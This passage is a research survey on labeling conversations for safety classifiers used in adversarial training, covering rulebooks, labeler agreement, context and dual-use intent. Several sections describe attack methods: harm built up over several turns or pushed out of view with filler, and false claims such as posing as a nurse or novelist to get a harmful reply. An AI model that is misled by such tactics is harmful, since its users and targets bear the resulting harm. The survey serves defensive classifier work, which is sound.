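The short definition worked no better than asking for opinions. People who received it seem to have relied on their own views instead, since the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about.

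Longer instructions don't always help. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) cites a 2017 study in which a definition of hate speech did not improve agreement, and a 2023 study in which more detailed guidelines changed the labels without necessarily improving them. Extra text presumably helps only if it settles cases that labelers encounter.

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Cisco researchers Berlin and Swanda (2026) compared one-paragraph definitions of harassment, non-violent crime and hate speech with much longer rulebooks that they call constitutions. The harassment rulebook is more than 300 lines long. Under it, harassment requires a real target, hostile personal intent, and behavior that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The rulebook also contains worked examples, rules for distinguishing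 harassment from neighboring categories, and a decision on every edge case the team has investigated. Labelers judge intent and content separately.

Short definitions left much open to interpretation for some categories. Berlin and Swanda had one model, GPT-5.4, apply different definitions of non-violent crime to the same conversations. Its verdicts differed on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on which two definitions they compared. For hate speech, which has a narrower meaning, its verdicts differed on at most 20 of every 1,000.

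Berlin and Swanda tested human labelers on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Four people labeled every conversation using the full rulebooks. Berlin and Swanda then counted how often three of the four were not unanimous on intent, and did the same for three AI models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) given the same rulebooks.

| Category | Split verdicts per 1,000, three people | Split verdicts per 1,000, three AI models |
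|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

In a set of 392 conversations, the number of split verdicts differs between people and models by about two for harassment and about four for hate speech. The difference is large only for non-violent crime, with 118 split verdicts among the people and 33 among the models.

Berlin and Swanda reviewed all 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority disagreed about intent, and found two systematic mistakes by the human labelers. Some labelers treated the categories as mutually exclusive, although the task called for a separate decision on each one. For example, after marking a conversation as financial harm, they did not also mark it as non-violent crime. Labelers also reacted to alarming language without checking for the required elements, as when they flagged a death threat that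 had no identifiable target.

Disagreement over piracy may explain most of the split verdicts on non-violent crime. About 100 conversations resembled a request to download a copyrighted movie for free. The rulebook lists piracy as an offense, but three of the four people did not flag these requests, perhaps because they did not think of piracy as a real crime. If the same person usually flagged them, and was among the three whose verdicts Berlin and Swanda counted, piracy accounts for most of the 118 split verdicts. In that case, reminding people about piracy during training might have removed much of the gap between people and models.

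Berlin and Swanda argue more broadly that nobody can hold a rulebook of this length in mind, so people rely on intuition instead of the written rules. This is plausible, and it doesn't contradict Röttger and colleagues, whose labelers had only one category to learn. But Berlin and Swanda did not compare people using the rulebooks with people using paragraphs, so their study doesn't show that the long documents made human labels worse.

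The study did make that comparison for AI models, using conversations from WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT use. In the most extreme case, disagreement between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 over harassing intent fell from 22.9 per 1,000 under the paragraph to 0.4 under the rulebook. The prevalence effect may explain part of this drop. Under the harassment rulebook, labelers should flag a conversation only when every element is unambiguously present, and two models that flag almost nothing will agree on almost every conversation. As few as 16 conversations in the study counted as harassment under the rulebook.

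The models' remaining disagreements were mostly borderline cases in which each model cited a different, real provision of the rulebook. Over 30 of these cases involved role-play about real people, and more than 20 involved a conflict between a rule about slurs and an exception for educational use.

### Consistent labels can still be wrong

Berlin and Swanda work for a vendor of AI security products. They have not released their rulebooks, so outsiders can't check the rulings. More fundamentally, agreement among labelers shows only that they apply a rulebook in the same way.

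Cisco's first harassment rulebook excluded political criticism of public figures, and it missed 65% of the harassment on HarmBench. Of the 26 conversations it missed, 17 asked the AI to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians, and six had generic targets, such as a child to bully. All four human labelers had called 23 of the 26 harassment. Labelers who followed the rulebook faithfully would have agreed with one another and labeled all 26 acceptable. After a series of narrow amendments, the share of harassment missed fell to 48%, and the share of acceptable conversations wrongly flagged fell from 1.7% to 1.2%.

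Berlin and Swanda treated the rulebook as right and the people as wrong in the piracy cases, but changed the rulebook to bring it closer to people's judgments in the case of the politicians. Both decisions seem reasonable, but no agreement score could have shown which to make. For adversarial training, a mistaken rule is more dangerous than a careless labeler, because a second labeler who follows the same rule will confirm the error.

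A small experiment in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measures crowd workers' consistency and correctness separately. It compares their labels on 20 texts under the original instructions and under an improved set with clearer rules and examples. With the improved set, the probability that two labels for the same text differed fell from 0.42 to 0.29. Correctness, measured as agreement with the researchers' own coders, rose only from 60% to 66%, which could easily be chance in so small a sample.

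AI labelers can be consistent because they share a definition that the developer never wrote. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez had nine models label online posts given only a category name, such as "toxic." Better prompts, most of which added the official definition, examples or both, corrected 34.8% of the models' errors. Their plain-language summary, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), uses the message "you are awful at this" to show why the definition matters. The message may be toxic under an online game's rules, but it isn't hate speech, because it targets no protected group.

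Casanova and colleagues also gave models definitions from the wrong dataset. The models changed their labels accordingly but remained about as confident, so developers can't use confidence to detect a mismatch. These models were older and smaller than those in the Cisco study, and they judged people's posts rather than AI outputs. Newer models probably follow a long definition more closely, but developers still have to check the labels against the intended policy.

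### Yes-or-no labels, scales and "unsure"

A yes-or-no label provides the verdict a classifier needs, but it doesn't record how serious a violation is or how sure the labeler was. A graded scale keeps more information but adds a new source of disagreement, because people use its points differently. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, four labelers ranked categories of harmful prompts in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99), yet their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. A single yes-or-no cutoff would therefore produce different labels from people who agreed about which harms were worse.

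Examples can help define the points on a scale. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) marked the bottom of its 0-to-100 scale with a question about the weather in Seattle and the top with one about trafficking children across borders. People judged the rest according to their own values, and they disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle range. Marking only the ends suits descriptive research, but a developer with one policy to apply would need examples near the cutoff, where the label changes.

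Labelers can also record doubt while still having to choose between safe and harmful. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), they rated prompts as completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful, and the researchers later merged these ratings into safe and harmful. Labelers mostly differed by one step without crossing between safe and harmful, but enough did cross to leave kappa at 0.55 on the merged labels.

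A middle category postpones the decision until someone uses the data. Qwen (2025), the team that develops Alibaba's AI models, added "controversial" to "safe" and "unsafe" in its safety classifier, Qwen3Guard. The label covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. To find such content, the team trained a strict model and a lenient one, then labeled as controversial the texts that the two models classified differently. Users of the classifier can treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

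Strict mode worked better on one dataset and loose mode on another. The team measured the classifier's performance with F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed harms and false alarms. On prompts from the Aegis dataset, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The people who labeled the two datasets had evidently used different standards for what counts as harmful. If the classifier had only two labels, a developer would have had to retrain it or adjust its threshold to match both datasets.

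An "unsure" option, which Aroyo and colleagues included in DICES, lets labelers admit doubt instead of guessing. An "unsure" answer is hard to use on its own, because it could mean that the text or the rule is unclear, or that the labeler doesn't know the subject. Labelers may also choose it to get past difficult items quickly. The developer must also decide how to count it, as Redwood did when it treated "Unsure" as injurious in training.

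For adversarial training, the best labeling form probably requires a yes-or-no answer and includes a separate box for doubt and a short list of reasons. Every item then has a label for training the classifier, and the people who maintain the rulebook learn which rules cause doubt.

### Revising an ambiguous rule

A pilot can also expose ambiguous rules. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot samples to find gaps in its guidelines, revised them, and only then had five people label each item. All five chose different labels on only about 1% of items, and the paper took this as a sign that the guidelines were clear. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing among a few labels will seldom all differ, even under a vague rule. To save experts' time, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) has several AI models label the data. Experts then use the models'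 disagreements to decide which definitions to revise.

Suppose a developer's rule for chatbots is "A reply is harmful if it accepts a false or demeaning claim by the user." Some labelers take "accepts" to mean agreeing with the claim. Others think a reply accepts a claim if it fails to object, which is how some DICES labelers viewed deflection.

The developer first asks the labelers who disagreed to highlight the words that decided their answers. Anyone who highlights the user's words needs a reminder that the task is to judge the AI's reply. If two labelers highlight the same part of the reply and still give different answers, the rule probably needs revision.

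Whoever is responsible for the policy then has to choose. If failing to object counts as acceptance, a chatbot trained on the labels may correct its users constantly. If only agreement counts, it can draw out a bigot's views indefinitely as long as it never endorses them. The developer might settle on this compromise:

> Judge only the chatbot's last reply. Mark it harmful if it does any of the following:
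> (a) states or implies that the user's false or demeaning claim is true;
> (b) supports the claim with a reason or example;
> (c) invites the user to say more about a claim that demeans a group of people, without disputing it.
> Changing the subject is acceptable, and so is quoting the claim to dispute it.

The table applies both readings of the old rule, and then the new rule, to four replies.

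| User's claim | Chatbot's reply | Old rule, "accepts" means agrees | Old rule, "accepts" means fails to object | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat | Praises nature and mentions Mount Everest | Acceptable | Harmful | Acceptable |
| Immigrants are lazy | "What have you seen them do?" | Acceptable | Harmful | Harmful under (c) |
| Vaccines contain tracking chips | "Yes, many people have noticed that." | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful under (a) |
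| Vaccines contain tracking chips | "I can see why that would worry you." | Unclear | Harmful | Unclear |

The sympathetic reply in the last row remains a problem, because some labelers will think it implies that the claim is true. The developer could add a ruling that sympathy with a feeling is not agreement with a claim. If such replies are rare, recording them as borderline cases may be enough.

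An AI model can help find other gaps. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) includes a prompt for generating short scenarios that comply with one version of a policy but violate another. The developer can run it in both directions to see what the revision newly permits and newly forbids, and check that each change was intentional.

If AI models will apply the rule, the developer should also test whether their verdicts change when it is reworded without changing its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an AI agent that republished copyrighted health information. The model DeepSeek judged this safe three times in a row, then unsafe after the researchers reworded the policy in this way.

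Labelers should then test the revised rule in a second pilot on new items, because it was written to fit the old ones. The person responsible for the policy should label the same items independently. If the labelers agree with one another more than before but don't match that person's labels any better, they may share a misreading of the rule. Someone also has to recheck the existing labels for items that the old and new rules would label differently, or the classifier will be trained on a mix of the two rules.

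## Deciding how much of the conversation labelers see

Labelers can follow a clear rule and still reach the wrong verdict because they haven't seen enough of the conversation. Redwood's labelers could tell that "It had the effect that you'd expect" described an injury only because the prompt included a gunshot. That prompt was short enough to show in full, but a chatbot conversation can contain hundreds of messages, so developers have to choose how much of it to show labelers.

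Earlier turns can make an ordinary reply harmful. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks how to get in shape for a big event. The chatbot recommends a moderate calorie deficit, at least 1,200 calories a day, and regular exercise. This is sensible advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. If the user mentioned the treatment ten messages earlier, a labeler who sees only the last exchange will probably label the reply safe.

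Earlier turns can also show that an alarming reply is harmless. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Kill the parent first, or it will keep producing children." If the user asked how to stop a runaway computer program, this is routine technical advice, because programmers call a program that starts other programs a parent and the programs it starts its children.

Labelers may also need context to judge quoted material. A reply that contains a racist slogan may endorse it or translate an old poster for a history student. *Calling the Bluff* (2026), on detecting harmful chats, instructs an AI labeler to record whether the speaker endorses the content, rejects it, reports it or treats it as hypothetical, with "unclear" as a fifth option. The AI labeler must abstain if it has too little context. Human labelers could use the same five options.

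*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues that context is part of what toxicity means, so nobody can measure the toxicity of a sentence in isolation. This is more persuasive for insults and threats, whose meaning depends on who is speaking to whom, than for instructions. An actor's death threat on stage doesn't threaten anyone, but a working bomb recipe is just as usable when a character in a novel recites it.

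Labelers also need a short description of where the system will run and who will use it, because whether an output is harmful depends partly on the product. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that accurate journalism may require descriptions of violence or drug use that a general-purpose chatbot should often avoid.

AI labelers may disregard such a description. Alloula and colleagues found that 13 AI judges rarely changed their verdicts when the stated policy conflicted with their default standard of safety. In an earlier study by Casanova and colleagues, models more often adopted unfamiliar definitions, perhaps because those definitions conflicted less with the models' safety training. The judges in Alloula and colleagues' 2026 study did use new facts. When the researchers explained recent slang and events in 194 prompts, the judges'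 F1 rose by an average of six points out of 100.

### How often context changed verdicts on toxic comments

The first controlled experiments used comments people had posted online. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 Wikipedia comments to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group judged every comment.

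In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 comments, each already labeled on its own by ten people, and had five new people label each one with the previous comment in view. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had the same pool of workers label 8,018 tweets with and without the preceding tweets, about three months apart.

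| Study | Items | Verdicts that changed | Share labeled toxic or abusive when context was added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | 5.2% | Rose from 4.4% to 6.4% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 online comments | 5.3% | Fell |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | 13% | Fell from 18% to 10% |

The direction of the change seems to depend on how people write on each site. Tweets often contain swearing between friends, which looks abusive in isolation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Menini and colleagues found that the association between profanity and the "abusive" label was 0.77 when workers saw single tweets and 0.39 when they saw the thread. On Wikipedia, context more often exposed an insult in a comment that had seemed polite. For example, "Great argument!" looks like praise on its own but is insulting as a reply to a comment calling someone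 stupid.

Context appeared to reduce abusive labels more in longer threads. When workers saw the thread, they called 12% of tweets abusive if one tweet came before, and only 6% if six or more did. Context doesn't explain all of this difference, because workers also called fewer tweets from the longest threads abusive when they saw them alone (14%, against 20% for the shortest). Still, seeing the thread cut the number of abusive labels by 56% in the longest threads and by 42% in the shortest.

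None of the three studies had a control in which two panels labeled the same items under the same conditions. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because a second panel of three often disagrees with the first. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) tried to separate the causes. One author read all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed in Menini's data and judged that labelers had needed the context in 55% of cases. In another 21%, the label given without context was a mistake that labelers could have avoided by reading the tweet carefully. In 14%, the tweet was unclear with or without context, and in the remaining 10%, the context had misled the labelers. These percentages depend on one person's judgment, but they suggest that nearly half of the changes were not corrections that required context.

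Context helped the classifiers of the time very little. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several on 10,000 comments labeled with context and on 10,000 others labeled without it. They found no consistent gain from using labels made with context or from giving the classifiers the context as input. Xenos and colleagues found that Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google, made smaller errors when it also received the previous comment, but only on comments where context had shifted the share of people calling them toxic by at least 20 percentage points. The benefit didn't show up on the full dataset. Current models can probably use context far better, but a test made up mostly of comments that people rate about the same with or without context still wouldn't show it.

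### Why small averages hide large effects

The average effect of context is small for two reasons. First, changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the 2020 experiment, context changed nine verdicts to toxic and four to acceptable, so the number of toxic comments rose by only five even though 13 verdicts changed. Second, most comments are plainly harmless whatever came before them, so including them lowers the average.

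Context has a much larger effect among comments that someone might flag. The group without context called 11 of the 250 comments toxic, and the group with context called 16 toxic. Only seven comments were called toxic by both groups. So of the 20 comments that either group called toxic, 13 (65%) got a different label with context. The same calculation for Menini's tweets gives about 1,070 out of 1,670, or 64%. If context was necessary for 55% of those changes, it determined the label for 7% of all tweets but about 35% of those that workers called abusive at least once.

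Developers can also search for context-dependent items. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict which comments people would judge differently in context, then used it to pick 250 comments from a pool of two million. Context shifted judgments by more than the expected sampling noise for 39.6% of these comments, compared with 17.2% of 250 random comments. An attacker who hides harm in earlier turns also selects for context-dependence, so the 5% figure from random comments is a poor guide to data collected for adversarial training.

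### Experiments on AI systems

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gave people the same requests to AI systems in different contexts. The contexts were based on contextual integrity, a theory from privacy research under which whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it and under what conditions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* entry lists 450 requests, each paired with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 crowd workers per item.

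Context had a statistically significant effect on people's verdicts (p < 0.0001). With so many labelers, this result rules out chance, but it doesn't measure how many verdicts changed. The researchers also designed each pair of contexts to differ in safety, so the experiment shows that context can change a verdict, but not how often it does in ordinary use. Seven AI judges, now old, matched the human majority on 78% to 89% of items. Commercial models in particular disagreed with people in the safe contexts, where the risk is a false positive.

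Kempermann and colleagues measured how much information about the user changes safety ratings, using an AI judge (OpenAI's o3) in place of human labelers. The judge rated the same replies about health and money from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for users with specific profiles. Replies about money averaged 4.8 without a profile. With a profile, they averaged 5.6 for users with low vulnerability, 4.7 for medium and 3.0 for high. The mean across the three groups was 4.4, only 0.4 below the rating without a profile, but the rating for highly vulnerable users was 1.8 below it.

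In a second experiment, the researchers added facts to the prompts, either those that users said they would disclose or those that professionals considered relevant to safety. Neither addition fully closed the gap. A labeler who reads the whole conversation may therefore still not know the fact that makes a reply dangerous, because the user never mentioned it.

Context can also come from an image. Barrios and Barrios audited six benchmarks for models that take images in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (November 2026). In one pair of test cases, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. One photo shows a rail yard from above, and the other was taken from the track. Advice about shutter speed is fine in the first case but needs a warning in the second.

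The audit found that some of these benchmarks can be solved without understanding the scene. On MSSBench chat, a rule that called every image longer than 640 pixels unsafe matched 82.3% of the labels. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4%. The benchmark's makers had taken the safe photos from an existing collection and the unsafe ones from the web, where images were larger. On another benchmark, HoliSafe, the best model using only the request ranked a random unsafe case above a random safe one 91% of the time.

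The individual labels may all be correct, but a classifier trained on them could learn to detect image size instead of danger. The same could happen with text if every harmful context were longer than its harmless counterpart. Developers who collect labels in varied contexts should make the two items in each pair as similar as possible except for the fact that changes the verdict. When Barrios and Barrios kept only 88 pairs with matching image sizes, the size rule did no better than chance, while Opus 5.5 scored 92%.

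### One message, several turns or the whole conversation

Recent projects have made different choices about how much context to use. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) judges each reply from the companion chatbot Replika against the user's previous message, because the same supportive tone can help someone with a minor worry and harm someone in acute danger. *Calling the Bluff* cuts long dialogues to their last eight turns. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers spoken dialogues, tells its human raters to consider every turn and not to guess at missing information.

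Each choice produces its own errors.

| What labelers see | Effect on false negatives | Effect on false positives |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | Misses "Yes, go ahead" in answer to a dangerous plan | Flags quotations, jokes and technical terms |
| The reply and the message before it | Misses facts from earlier turns and harm that builds slowly | Clears most of these, but may flag role-play that began earlier |
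| The last several turns | Misses anything older, which an attacker can push out of view with filler | Clears more role-play and running jokes |
| The whole conversation | Misses least if people read it all, but a false story may persuade them | Clears most, but an ugly earlier turn may taint a harmless reply |

Attacks that build over several turns are a good reason to show labelers more of the conversation, because a labeler who sees only the last turn may find nothing wrong with it. *MTMCS-Bench*, by Liu, Kim and colleagues, contains paired safe and unsafe dialogues about images. In some, the risk escalates over several turns, and in others it appears when the context switches.

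The main drawback of showing labelers the full conversation is reading time. At 240 words a minute, a 150-word reply takes less than 40 seconds to read, while a conversation of 20 such messages takes more than 12 minutes. For 1,000 replies from 1,000 conversations, labelers would read for about 10 hours if they saw only the replies and about 208 hours if they saw the full conversations. If they judge all ten of the chatbot's replies as they read a conversation, the reading time falls to 75 seconds per label. However, ten labels from one conversation cover fewer kinds of failure than ten from different conversations.

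In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, five researchers read transcripts in order and coded each turn in light of the surrounding dialogue. They coded harm to the user only if the dialogue linked the bad outcome to the AI. This rule prevents false positives when someone merely tells a chatbot about a bad week, but it misses harm when the evidence is outside the transcript.

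Labelers who know how a conversation ends may read too much into its beginning. For *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), people labeled 2,177 dialogues turn by turn after learning the attacker's goal. Knowing the goal helps labelers spot the first step of a slow attack. But a classifier in use has only the turns so far, and training it on labels made with hindsight may teach it to block innocent openings. To avoid this, the labeling page can reveal one turn at a time and save each verdict before showing the next turn.

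Showing labelers more text doesn't guarantee that they will use it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues included more of the thread, workers tended to ignore the context completely. The team went back to showing only the previous comment and the title, and asked whether the previous comment was less toxic, more toxic or equally toxic compared with the one being labeled. Workers had to read the previous comment to answer. For a long conversation, a developer could ask labelers which turn most affected their verdict.

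A cheaper arrangement is to show the last exchange and let labelers open the rest when they are unsure. The errors this fixes will mainly be false positives, because labelers look for an explanation when a reply seems alarming but have no reason to look further when it seems fine, as the diet advice does. To catch false negatives, the developer also needs an automated search of earlier turns for facts such as illness or age, and a random sample of conversations that labelers must read in full. The sample shows how often labelers reach the wrong answer from the last exchange alone.

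The classifier should see as much of the conversation as the labelers did. If labelers read the whole conversation but the classifier receives only the reply, the same diet advice will be labeled harmful in one training example and acceptable in another, and nothing in the classifier's input can explain the difference. Adding more adversarial examples labeled this way won't help. The test set's labels, however, should reflect the full conversation even if the classifier can't see it. Otherwise, the measured failure rate will leave out every failure that depends on the missing context.

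### When the context is false

CASE-Bench participants received each context as a description of the situation. In a real conversation, the only evidence of the context is often the user's word. *Context Misleads LLMs* notes that malicious users often supply deceptive context to obtain harmful answers. A labeler who believes an attacker's claim to be a nurse or a novelist may judge a harmful reply to be safe.

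One defense is to hide the misleading frame from labelers. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), the refusal test that CASE-Bench took its requests from, labelers judged whether a reply fulfilled the plain harmful request, even when the model had received a reworded version. This works when testers wrote the attack and so know the request behind it. For conversations with real users, nobody has a plain version to show, and removing the frame would also remove context that users gave honestly.

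Developers can instead separate what they know from what the user claims. The labeling page might show the product description and the operator's instructions in one box, marked as true, and the conversation in another. Labelers would then ask whether the reply would still be acceptable if the user's claim were false. If a user claims to be a novelist, for example, a murder scene with no usable method passes this test, but a working recipe for nerve gas fails it.

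Labelers can reasonably accept claims that make a reply look more dangerous while doubting those that would excuse a dangerous reply. An attacker gains little by pretending to have had anorexia, and wrongly believing the claim leads to a needlessly cautious answer. This policy will produce some false positives, mostly affecting honest professionals who can't prove who they are.

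## Judging intent and dual-use requests

Labelers can apply the same rule to the same conversation, agree on what every sentence means, and still disagree about whether the chatbot should have answered. They often disagree because they made different guesses about who was asking and why.

A dual-use request is one whose answer can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A question about how predators win children's trust, for example, could come from a worried parent or from a predator. If the user doesn't state a purpose, the labeler has to guess it.

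Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of the cases on which leading AI models still disagreed under their long rulebooks. In most of these cases, a person had to decide how suspicious to be of the user before reaching a verdict. The rulebooks set a level of caution, such as "high" or "moderate," but models given the same level still decided the same cases differently.

### One request, two verdicts

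Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, discusses a user who asks which household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. Anthropic recommends imagining that 1,000 people sent the message. Most are probably curious or worried about safety, but a few may want to hurt someone.

Suppose labelers accept a reply if it does more good than harm across all 1,000 people:

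(1,000 − M) × B > M × H

Here M is the number of malicious askers, B is the average benefit to a non-malicious asker, and H is the average added harm from answering a malicious asker. Added harm means harm beyond what that person could have done without the reply, so it is small when the information is easy to find elsewhere.

Two labelers judge a reply that names products people should never mix and explains why. Both set B at 1 unit. The first assumes 5 malicious askers who would each cause 10 units of added harm, and the second assumes 50 who would each cause 40. The table compares total harm with total benefit for every combination of these invented numbers.

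| | 10 units of added harm each | 40 units of added harm each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 malicious askers | 50 against 995: acceptable | 200 against 995: acceptable |
| 50 malicious askers | 500 against 950: acceptable | 2,000 against 950: harmful |

The first labeler (top left) accepts the reply, and the second (bottom right) marks it harmful. Both read the reply correctly and apply the same rule.

Anthropic thinks it is probably fine to answer this question, because the information is widely available and gives little help to anyone who would abuse it. It wants Claude to be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making such gases. The tolerable number of malicious askers also depends on the stakes. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some requests even if only one asker in a million could use the answer to harm other people, and to fulfill other requests even if most askers had bad intentions.

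A labeler who reads one conversation has almost no evidence about M, so two labelers who disagree about it could fail to settle the question by discussion. In red-teaming, everyone who wrote an attack was playing a malicious user, but the finished system will mostly serve ordinary people. A labeler who knows that a prompt came from red-teaming may treat every asker as malicious, while another labeler imagines the general public. The instructions should therefore specify whose requests to imagine.

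AI labelers also differ in how readily they treat a request as ambiguous. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models sort 300 requests as safe, dual-use or unsafe. The requests were for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. One model labeled 14% of them dual-use, and another labeled 59%.

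### What people infer from borderline prompts

*Paved with True Intents* (June 2026) introduced AIMS, a dataset for which six students described in one sentence what each user wanted and judged whether the prompt was harmful. The students did not see any replies, so their labels apply to the requests rather than to AI outputs.

To select difficult prompts, the researchers trained three classifiers on a tenth of the English training prompts in WildGuardMix and ran them on the rest. They kept the prompts that the classifiers rated, on average, 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. About 70% of these are labeled adversarial in WildGuardMix.

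The students first practiced on 30 shared prompts. Their instructions were to infer the goal from the text alone, without speculating about deeper motives, and to describe what the user wanted rather than how the user disguised it. The final dataset has 1,724 labels on 1,275 prompts.

Two or more students labeled each of 225 prompts, which gave 945 pairs of labels. Kappa was 0.55 for the merged safe-or-harmful labels. If about half the labels were "harmful," that means the students agreed on roughly 78% of pairs. A prompt with six labelers contributes 15 pairs and a prompt with two contributes only one, so a minority of prompts may have strongly influenced kappa.

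Labelers may infer the same goal but judge it differently. One user asked for an insult for someone with a hairy back. The student who labeled the request described the user's goal as getting ways to insult someone and chose "completely harmful." Another person could write the same description and consider the request a harmless joke.

The students' labels differed from the original WildGuardMix labels on 27.5% of prompts. The students changed 15.2% of all prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among other prompts (7.0%), which is consistent with cover stories having made some harmful prompts look safe in the original labeling. But if two students would have disagreed on about 22% of such prompts, much of the 27.5% could be ordinary disagreement. The rate of differing labels is probably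 lower for WildGuardMix as a whole, since the researchers selected prompts that confused classifiers.

A training experiment gives some evidence that the new labels were better. The researchers trained the same model on the same prompts with different labels. Its average F1 on other safety tests was 80.0 with the original labels, 81.1 with the students' labels, and 82.2 with the students' labels and descriptions of intent.

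Training rewarded the best classifier for giving the correct label and for describing the user's goal in a way that another AI model judged to match the student's description. It scored 83.6, compared with 81.8 for a version rewarded only for its labels and answer format, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Another method trained a classifier to prefer the students' descriptions over mistaken ones that led to the wrong label. Its selected run scored 81.2, but ten runs averaged 79.5, barely above the starting score of 79.2.

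These gains show that describing the user's goal helps a classifier match the labels in other datasets, whose labelers had to make their own guesses about users. Comparing descriptions also requires judgment. Two people who checked whether 100 AI-written descriptions seriously misrepresented the user's goal agreed on 80% of them. The simplest classifier trained on intent often repeated a prompt's cover story as the user's real aim. About 30% of its errors remained uncorrected by any of the more elaborate methods, including some that involved dual-use requests.

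### Separate labels for intent and content

Berlin and Swanda propose giving every conversation two yes-or-no labels for each category of harm. The intent label records whether someone tried to cause harm or obtain harmful material. The content label records whether harmful material appeared anywhere in the conversation.

| Intent | Content | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Someone sought harm, and the system didn't supply it | A user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker, and the chatbot refuses |
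| No | Yes | Harmful material appeared despite an innocent request | A user asks for a summary of a forum thread, and the summary repeats abuse of a real person |
| Yes | Yes | The safeguards failed, if the system supplied the material | The chatbot writes the defamatory message |
| No | No | The conversation is clean, even if the topic is sensitive | A user asks what counts as defamation, and the chatbot explains |

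A single label would combine the first three rows, although they need different responses. The operator of a consumer chatbot may only need to block harmful content. A company's security team may also want to know about employees who repeatedly ask for harmful content, even if the chatbot always refuses.

For adversarial training, the content label is closer to what developers need, because a refused attack isn't a failure. But the content label also covers material from the user or from a retrieved document. If a user pastes in a threat and the chatbot declines to improve it, both labels may be positive even though the chatbot did nothing wrong. Developers therefore need a third label that records where the harmful material came from.

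Using separate labels for intent and content makes suspicion of the user less likely to affect the verdict on the reply. Labelers must still guess the intent behind a dual-use request with no stated purpose. Content is also not always easier to judge than intent. When given only a one-paragraph definition, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content nearly twice as often as about harassing intent.

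### OpenAI's shift to judging the output

Developers used to focus on whether a model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. Over-refusal test sets such as XSTest (2024) checked whether models refused harmless prompts containing alarming words. The general-purpose models tested in *Paved with True Intents* scored between 86 and 92 on XSTest without extra training. Such tests have limited value for dual-use requests, where the best reply may be a partial answer.

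*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from deciding whether to refuse based on a user's inferred intent. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. Someone who wanted the details for a harmful purpose could have gotten them by using the more neutral wording.

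OpenAI's previous policy on illegal activity depended on whether the prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy depends on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation." For example, a chatbot may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not specific guidance. In response to the fireworks request, GPT-5 withheld the numbers, recommended professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a generic model of the circuit.

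During training, a response earned this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. If a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.5 for safety, because it goes slightly beyond what the policy allows, its reward is 0.45. A more general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.6, so training favors it. A severe violation scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is.

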